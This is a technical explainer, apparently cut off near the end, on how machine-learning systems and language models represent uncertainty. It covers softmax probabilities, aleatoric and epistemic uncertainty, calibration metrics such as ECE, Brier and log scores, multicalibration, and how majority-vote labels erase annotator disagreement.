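# How machine-learning systems represent and communicate uncertainty

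## Probability, confidence and the two kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning systems that sort images, forecast demand or answer questions mostly do so by assigning a probability to each possible answer for a given input. Together, these probabilities form the system's predictive distribution. Users rarely see this distribution and instead get a single label, forecast or sentence. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to estimate the uncertainty behind that output, check the estimate against the facts, and report it to someone who has to act.

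A language model can output a single definite answer even when its probability distribution is spread over many. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open language model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply only if it knew, and to give a day and a month. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

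The model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that its probability is spread over much of the calendar. Suppose, for illustration, that it gave 4% to 3 July, 3% each to 15 June and 1 January, and divided the remaining 90% among the other dates. Its confidence in "03-07", meaning the probability it assigns to the answer it gives, is then 4%. That is higher than the 1 in 365 that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives for a blind guess, but still too low to rely on. Yet the reply has the same form as "14-03", the correct reply for Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears so often in training text that large models seldom get it wrong.

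### From scores to probabilities

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph the network computes one score per class, also called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

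| Class | Score | Exponential of score | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 2.32 |

The system outputs "cat", with confidence 0.66. Adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling every score would keep "cat" as the top label but raise its probability to 0.86, so two networks can give identical labels with very different confidence. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the designers chose, so even for a photograph of a bicycle, the system would divide the probability among cat, dog and fox.

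Confidence applies to one answer, while *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using "uncertainty" for the whole distribution over possible answers. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. A model that puts 50% on 3 July and 50% on 4 July has an entropy of 1 bit. If it instead spreads the second 50% evenly over the 364 dates other than 3 July, the entropy is about 5.3 bits, though its confidence in 3 July is still 50%.

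The last column of the table is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. For one photograph it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the reference label, the answer that the dataset records as correct. The lecture notes *Text Classification* (2026) derive it from maximum likelihood, since minimising the total loss is the same as choosing the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. The loss rises steeply for confident errors. It is 4.6 when $p$ is 1% and 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million.

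This loss is lowest on average when probabilities match frequencies. If the network cannot tell apart many photographs, 70% of them cats and 30% dogs, and gives each the same probability $q$ of being a cat, its average loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 1.39 at $q = 0.99$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$. But if the network can memorise which training photographs were cats, the same loss pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

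### Answers built one token at a time

A language model is a classifier of the same sort, whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token and applies softmax. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole text accordingly, as a product of conditional probabilities:

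$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

The 4% for 3 July could be the product of three token probabilities. The model might assign 0.10 to "03" as the first token, nearly 1 to the hyphen after it, and 0.40 to "07" after that, which gives about 0.04. Once "03" is in the text, every later probability is conditional on it, so dates on other days of the month are ruled out.

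Liu and colleagues take the product of the token probabilities as the basic confidence score for a generated text, but this is a poor estimate of the probability that what the text asserts is true. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, even though every token was likely. Different wordings of the same claim, such as "3 July", "July 3rd" and "the third of July", also divide the claim's probability among them.

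Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, using the cross-entropy loss. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks that a program can grade. This training changes the model's probabilities as well as the style of its replies. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities track its accuracy closely, but they track it less well after reinforcement learning.

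### Where a system's uncertainty shows

To find out how uncertain a language model is, a user can read its predictive distribution, ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers vary, or ask it how confident it is. The number or phrase it gives in reply is its stated confidence. Companies often withhold the token probabilities of their best models, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost of a query, while asking for a percentage in the reply adds almost nothing to that cost.

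These measurements often disagree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They used softmax probabilities over the option letters, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, a percentage the model wrote, and a verbal hedge that they converted to a probability using native speakers' ratings. The option-letter probabilities matched the models' actual accuracy best, and the written percentages matched it worst. Some verbalised estimates fell below 25% on questions with four options, which is too low for a best guess because the most probable of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

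It is clearer that the measures of confidence disagree than which of them is better. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let a smaller set of models write freely, hedges did better than average token probabilities. They attribute this to token probabilities tracking the fluency of the text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes a similar conflict among earlier studies, some favouring stated confidence and others token probabilities, and shows that which does better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

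Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report a sharper case in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B at random, with a 70% chance of A, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose A every time. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B. The skew came from the token probabilities, not from chance. On some of their tasks, the leading token's score exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14, which softmax turns into odds of over a million to one. The model's repeated answers were therefore consistent with its predictive distribution, but its stated 70/30 split contradicted both.

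The prompt in that experiment contained the 70/30 split, so the model could describe it by doing little more than repeating the prompt. Jang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 public-opinion questions, in which GPT-4o's direct estimate of how people had answered was about twice as close to the real survey as the pooled replies of simulated respondents. Those estimates describe public opinion, however, rather than the model's own spread of answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* that even reasoning models described their own spread poorly. A model's summary was faithful when the researchers first sampled many of its answers and then had it summarise them. A percentage in a reply is also generated text, and whether it matches the model's distribution needs to be tested in each case.

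### Calibration

The usual test of a probability comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, rain falls on 30% of the days with a forecast close to 30%, and the same match holds at every other value the forecaster uses. For a system that answers questions, the same test applies to whether its answers are correct, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Measuring the mismatch requires further choices about testing methods.

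This definition of calibration uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it doesn't require a true probability of rain on a particular Tuesday. Dawid doubts that such a probability has practical meaning, since it would require a set of days identical in every relevant respect, and forecasters might well disagree about which days those were.

Calibration is a weak requirement, however. If rain falls on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. Suppose rain comes in spells, with a 60% chance after a wet day and about 17% after a dry one. The constant forecast is then far too low after wet days and too high after dry ones, but these errors cancel out in the overall tally. One of Dawid's checks would reveal them by comparing forecast and frequency only on days that follow rain. A useful forecaster must also distinguish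 wet days from dry ones, an ability known as discrimination.

The birthday model could also pass the calibration test. If about 4 in 100 of the guesses to which it assigns a 4% probability are right, its distribution is calibrated at that level. But a reader who sees only the dates, without the probabilities, and takes them as fact will be wrong about 96 times in 100.

Cross-entropy training pushes a base model towards a limited kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues consider taking all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor, and rescaling everything so that the total is 1 again. If the model gave that group more total probability than the distribution its training text came from does, a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss; if it gave the group less, a factor slightly above 1 would. Neither change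 helps at a minimum of the loss, so the model and the training distribution must give the group the same total probability. This match at a single threshold is much weaker than Dawid's match at every forecast value.

Dawid's main theorem is that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who updates them on each day's weather, must be certain that he will turn out well calibrated in the long run, however badly he has done so far. Dawid treats this as an embarrassment for the theory, because real forecasts are rarely that well calibrated. It also means that internal consistency does not guarantee calibration, so someone has to check the forecasts against what happened.

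### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A forecast of 50% can describe two different situations. In one, such as the toss of a fair coin, 50% is the best available forecast of heads, and recording a thousand more tosses will not improve it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses this coin as its example of aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. The word comes from *alea*, Latin for dice.

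A forecaster who doesn't know a coin's bias, and considers every bias equally likely, also starts at 50%. After $r$ heads in $n$ tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next toss is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, a rule Dawid gives as an example. This probability is 75% after eight heads in ten tosses and 79.9% after 800 in 1,000. Over those 1,000 tosses, the forecaster's uncertainty about the bias, measured as a standard deviation, falls from 0.29 to about 0.013. This uncertainty is called epistemic, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), because it is due to what the forecaster or model has not learned. The next toss is still uncertain, with a roughly 80% chance of heads, and this remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric.

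Before the first toss, a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% probability of heads, so a single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. More training data may help with the coin of unknown bias but would not help with the fair one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, connect the growing interest in distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty with the use of machine learning in practical applications where safety matters.

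The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the analyst holds fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so for that person part of the aleatoric uncertainty has become epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that the same shift happens in classification when engineers measure something new about each case. The photographs that were 70% cats and 30% dogs are irreducibly ambiguous at one resolution but may be easy to classify at a higher one. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the split depends on the class of models considered, because a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

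*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise calls the boundary a decision about where to stop refining. It adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate. The bicycle among the cats, dogs and foxes is an example of this third kind. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way scheme is too simple for machine learning. This objection applies most strongly to methods that try to measure the two parts separately.

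For language models, the distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer as written. They class this uncertainty as aleatoric, and it disappears once the user names the country. Uncertainty about Kalai's birthday is epistemic because the date is a fixed fact. To reduce it, the model needs a document that contains the date, since learning a million other people's birthdays would not help.

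## How to test whether confidence matches accuracy

A calibration test starts with a list of answers, the system's confidence in each, and whether each was right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, then gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right. Its average confidence is 0.78, but its accuracy is 0.69.

Tests of whether confidence matches accuracy work best when answers are short and clearly right or wrong. An answer normally counts as right if it matches the dataset's reference label, so a mistaken or disputed label distorts every measure that relies on it. Long answers are harder to score because they can mix true and false claims, such as eight true and two false. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that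 existing metrics miss much of the meaning of longer texts.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system has all its points on the diagonal. The system above has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.75), which shows overconfidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams back to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920. Human experts can do much worse than this system. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock's study of pundits, in which optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time.

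Most systems produce many different confidence values, so analysts sort the answers into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. For the 100 answers, this gives $0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.09$.

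Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident system. In the example, the signed gap is $0.78 - 0.69 = 0.09$, the same as the ECE, because no bin is underconfident. If 33 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right, the signed gap would be zero, but the ECE would be 0.18.

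A forecaster that gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.69 is perfectly calibrated, like the constant 30% rain forecast. Its ECE is therefore zero, so it beats the original system by that measure.

### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. If $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

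A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is $45(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 24(0.16) + 16(0.36) = 22.2$, so the Brier score is 0.222.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. To see why, suppose the true chance of being right is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$. The expected score is

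$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The reported probability affects expected squared error only through $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when the report matches the true probability ($p = q$). Average absolute error can instead reward overstated confidence. A forecaster who is right 69% of the time would have an average absolute error of 0.43 by honestly reporting 0.69, but only 0.31 by claiming certainty every time.

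The log score is the cross-entropy loss from training, applied to whether each answer was right:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The log score is also proper, and it comes to 0.662 for the 100 answers. It differs most from the Brier score in how it penalizes wrong answers given with complete certainty. If the system had given one of its 15 wrong answers at 1.0 instead of 0.9, its Brier score would have risen from 0.222 to 0.224, while its log score would have become infinite. Whether that is a strength or a nuisance depends on how bad one confident error would be in use.

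Both scores should be read alongside accuracy. The Brier score here measures how well a system judges its own answers, not how often they are right. On questions with four options, blind guessing with 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. Lower scores are better, so this beats the 0.222 of a system that is right 69% of the time. Blind guesses are mostly wrong, so low confidence in them is usually close to the outcome. A system could get a perfect score of 0 by answering every question wrongly with zero confidence.

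### Why the constant forecaster scores better

The forecaster who always says 0.69 has a Brier score of 0.214 and a log score of 0.619, better than the original system on both. A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from. Writing $\text{acc}$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

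The equation is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Reliability is the squared counterpart of the ECE, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between bins, and a high value lowers the Brier score. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

For the original system the three parts are $0.0135 - 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.2220$. For the constant forecaster they are $0 - 0 + 0.2139$. Sorting its answers into a better group and a worse one lowered the original system's Brier score by 0.0054, but overconfidence raised it by 0.0135. Once the data are in, the overconfidence is easy to correct by changing every 0.9 to 0.75. This sets reliability to zero and leaves resolution unchanged, so the score falls to 0.2085, below the constant forecaster's 0.2139.

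Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, combine the last two terms into a single "refinement" score, the average variance of outcomes within a bin. In their example, rainy and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days is miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the one who always says 50%. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

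*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper scoring rule splits into calibration and refinement in the same way. If a forecaster's calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it also goes to zero under every bounded proper rule, a class that excludes the log score. Refinement, however, can rank forecasters differently under different rules. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper rule. Two calibrated systems may therefore have no single correct ranking, and the choice between them depends on what the user will do with the forecasts.

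### Discrimination and abstention

Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the 69 right answers with each of the 31 wrong ones gives 2,139 pairs. In 720 of them the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and in 1,059 the two are tied. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is $(720 + 529.5)/2139 = 0.58$, not much above the constant forecaster's 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would stay the same if 0.9 were changed to 0.75 or if every confidence were halved, although halving would ruin the calibration.

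For a system that may abstain, the practical question is how many errors it avoids by staying silent when its confidence is low. Suppose it answers only when its confidence is at least $t$. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge t\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge t,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : p_i \ge t\}}$$

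The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold $t$ changes. The example system covers 60% of the questions at a risk of 25% when the threshold is 0.9, and all of them at a risk of 31% when it is 0.6. The constant forecaster can abstain only at random, so its expected risk is 31% at any coverage. A perfect ranking would put all 69 right answers first and keep the risk at zero up to a coverage of 69%. The area under the curve, with ties broken at random, is 0.264 for the example system, 0.31 for the constant forecaster and 0.054 for the perfect ranking.

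Leaving out abstentions can distort the other scores, because a model that refuses the hardest questions would look better calibrated than one that attempts them. To prevent this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues score each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier | Log | AUROC | Risk at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.662 | 0.58 | 25% |
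| Always 0.69 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.619 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Corrected (0.75 and 0.6) | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.607 | 0.58 | 25% |

The original and corrected systems have the same risk-coverage curve, but a user still needs calibrated confidence to choose a threshold. Suppose the user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer, loses 4 by acting on a wrong one, and scores 0 by ignoring an answer. Acting on an answer then raises the expected score only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. A user who trusts the original system acts on the 60 answers at 0.9 and ends up with $45 - 60 = -15$ points. With the corrected system or the constant forecaster, the user never acts and ends up with 0. If a wrong answer loses only 2.5 points, the break-even chance is about 71%. A user of the original system then gains 7.5 points, while a user of the constant forecaster still ends up with 0.

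Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the general result in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, users with no other information do best by treating its confidence as the true chance, whatever their payoffs. If it is miscalibrated, users with certain payoffs will lose by trusting it. For payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss per question is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, or between 0.0081 and 0.18 for the original system. The user who lost 15 points over 100 questions lost 0.03 per question on that scale.

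### How binning distorts the ECE

The ECE of a real system depends on the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin. In the variant where 33 of the 40 answers at 0.6 were right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78 in a single bin from 0 to 1, so the ECE would be zero instead of 0.18.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Few answers fall in each, so chance alone can produce gaps between confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated system that gave 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6 would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average. This false error grows with more bins. When each bin holds only one answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, and the ECE mostly measures how far the confidences are from certainty.

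Binned ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Gopalan and Hu describe a population in which half the cases are positive and half negative. A predictor that gives 0.5 to all of them is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.499 to the negative cases and 0.501 to the positive ones, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because every case at 0.501 is positive and every case at 0.499 is negative. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, and the binned ECE is also 0.499. With nine or eleven equal bins, both groups fall in the middle bin, and the binned ECE is 0.

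The large value carries some information, because anyone who noticed the pattern could turn these forecasts into perfect ones. But a user who takes them at face value sees almost the same forecasts as before, and a change of 0.001 would restore calibration. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) characterises jumps of this kind and proposes a continuous alternative.

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with smoothing. For each answer they take the residual $y_i - p_i$, which is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. They spread it over nearby confidence values with a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so that none of its area is lost. They then add up the curves and measure the total area between the sum and zero:

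$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt$$

Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their confidences are close together compared with $\sigma$, but not if they are far apart. Widening the curve never increases the result, so there is exactly one width at which the result equals the width. Błasiok and Nakkiran report this value as SmoothECE. It is about 0.02 for the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501. For the original 100 answers it is 0.09, the same as the ECE, because all the excess confidence is at one value, with nothing to cancel it.

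They also prove that SmoothECE is at least $d/2$ and at most $2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. These bounds are loose. For the 0.499 and 0.501 forecasts, $d$ is 0.001, so SmoothECE could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.063, but it can't jump to 0.499.

Bins are still a reasonable choice when a forecaster uses only a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of Finnish rain forecasts, which come in multiples of 10%, so each value can have its own bin. Choosing the smoothing width automatically also makes results harder to compare with older ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes the width at 0.05 so that its results resemble those from bins of that width, although this slightly weakens the guarantees. Smoothing doesn't solve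 the constant forecaster problem, since a system that always outputs 0.69 still gets zero calibration error. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly criticizes SmoothECE plots for omitting sharpness, a quantity close to resolution, which makes it hard to compare two correction methods.

### Errors that cancel between subgroups

A point can fall exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose half of the 40 answers at 0.6 concern medicine and half concern law, and that 18 of the 20 medical answers are right but only 6 of the 20 legal ones. In total, 24 of the 40 answers are right, which is exactly 60%, yet the system is underconfident by 30 percentage points on medicine and overconfident by 30 on law. Finer bins or smoothing can't reveal this, because all 40 answers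 have the same confidence. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the total.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The designer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$. Apart from values too rare to matter, the predictor must then satisfy

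$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - p(x) \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group $S$ in the collection and every confidence value $v$. In the example, with medicine and law as groups and a tolerance of 0.05, the system fails in both groups at $v = 0.6$.

A program can repair such failures one at a time by finding a group and a confidence value where the average error is too large, shifting those confidences by that error, and searching again. Each shift lowers the expected Brier score, which cannot go below zero, so the process must end. Moving the medical answers to 0.9 and the legal ones to 0.3 would lower the Brier score of the 100 answers by 0.036, much more than the 0.0135 from correcting the 0.9s. The repair improves resolution as well as calibration because it uses the subject of the question, which the original confidences did not reflect.

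Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The groups must be large because nobody can estimate accuracy at a given confidence from three cases. The guarantee also covers only the groups in the collection. A predictor multicalibrated for medicine and law could still give the same confidence to its answers about contracts, which might all be right, and its answers about tax, which might nearly all be wrong.

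### Passing the test without knowledge

The constant forecaster must know the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. In the paper's setting, someone forecasts the chance of rain each day and sees that day's weather before making the next forecast. By randomising, the forecaster can bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, for any sequence of weather.

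The calibration guarantee depends on randomising the forecasts. If the forecaster's method has no random element, an opponent who knows the method and controls the weather can work out the next forecast and make it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) notes that randomising does not help if the opponent sees the forecast before choosing the weather. The guarantee holds when neither side knows the other's choice for that day.

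*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof, which Hart first presented in 1995, that a forecaster who randomises can be close to calibrated against any opponent. The proof treats forecasting as a game in which the opponent decides whether it rains, with a fixed number of days and a finite list of permitted forecasts, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. If the opponent had to announce a strategy in advance, possibly a random one, the forecaster could compute the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted value, and be close to calibrated. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who commits first in a finite zero-sum game, provided both players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have one random strategy that works against every opponent. Hart shows that $N^3$ days are enough for a calibration error of at most $1/N$, so 1,000 days are enough for an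 error of 0.1 and a million for an error of 0.01.

A trained model answering a fixed set of test questions usually gets no feedback on one answer before it gives the next, so the theorem does not explain how such a model comes to be calibrated. But it shows that good calibration, even over a long record and under hostile conditions, is not evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the process it is predicting.

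One reply is to use proper scores, which reward resolution as well as calibration. No method can guarantee a low Brier score whatever the weather. If each day's rain is a fair coin toss, every forecaster averages about 0.25 or worse in the long run. A low score is therefore harder to obtain by a trick, but a poor score does not prove that the forecaster is ignorant. In their 2011 review, Foster and Vohra point out that the best achievable log score equals the entropy of the process, so a tester would have to know that entropy in advance to tell whether a forecaster had reached it. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate a single one.

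A forecaster can even beat another's Brier score without knowing anything about the questions. *Calibeating*, by Foster and Hart, describes a rival who replaces each of an expert's rain forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert gave the same forecast. The rival gets all its resolution from the expert, yet in the long run its Brier score is lower by the expert's entire calibration error. Over a long run of answers like the original 100, this method would change 0.9 to about 0.75 and lower the score from 0.222 towards 0.2085.

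Subgroup tests also help less if the forecaster knows them in advance. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones. A constant 50% forecast is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Yet Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check in any countable list, such as the list of all checks that a computer program could carry out. Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. If a test gives a result in finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some forecaster who doesn't know them can also pass it with high probability.

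This result does not apply when forecasters are compared with an informed rival, because an ignorant forecaster does not know what the rival will say. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which Foster and Vohra describe, checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast the other makes. The constant forecast of 0.69 would fail against the corrected system because it is too low on the answers that system puts at 0.75 and too high on those it puts at 0.6. But one of the forecasters must be informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when none of them knows the truth, they can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

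The theorems also place no limit on how much computation the ignorant strategy needs. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. The test interprets the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a list of its possible factors. A forecaster fails if a correct factorisation appears and they had not given it a high probability. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient ignorant forecaster can pass this test, although Sandroni's theorem implies that an inefficient one can.

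## How datasets record disagreement and doubt, and what they leave out

Most of the reference labels used in calibration tests come from people. A dataset's creators usually show each item to a few annotators, often crowd workers, ask them to choose from a fixed list, and publish the most common choice. This method, majority voting, discards the split in the votes, so a comment that all five annotators called toxic gets the same label as one that three of the five called toxic.

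Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that a single label makes sense for questions such as whether a photograph contains a bird, but often doesn't for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when annotators give their best judgement, for instance because the item is ambiguous or several answers are acceptable. The term excludes slips of attention, which count as errors.

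Anyone who trains and tests a model on one published label per item relies on five assumptions, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has one right answer | Readers differ over whether a request is polite | Near-certainty on items that people dispute |
| The listed labels cover every case | A scrawl that is no digit, in a dataset labelled 0 to 9 | Probability divided among wrong answers |
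| Annotators are interchangeable | One annotator is careless, or all share one background | Predictions that copy the habits of whoever did the labelling |
| The majority is right | Most viewers read a badly written 7 as a 1 | Confident repetition of the mistake |
| The sample resembles future cases | The horses in the dataset include no zebras | Accuracy and calibration that do not carry over to use |

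### How majority voting turns a 60/40 split into certainty

Suppose ten annotators label each of 100 similar items, and on every item six choose A and four choose B. Majority voting labels all 100 items A, so the training data omits the B votes. If a model gives A the probability $q$ on every item, its average cross-entropy loss is $-\ln q$, which keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. A calibration test on similar items with majority labels also omits the B votes, so it then finds a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 100%, and the model passes.

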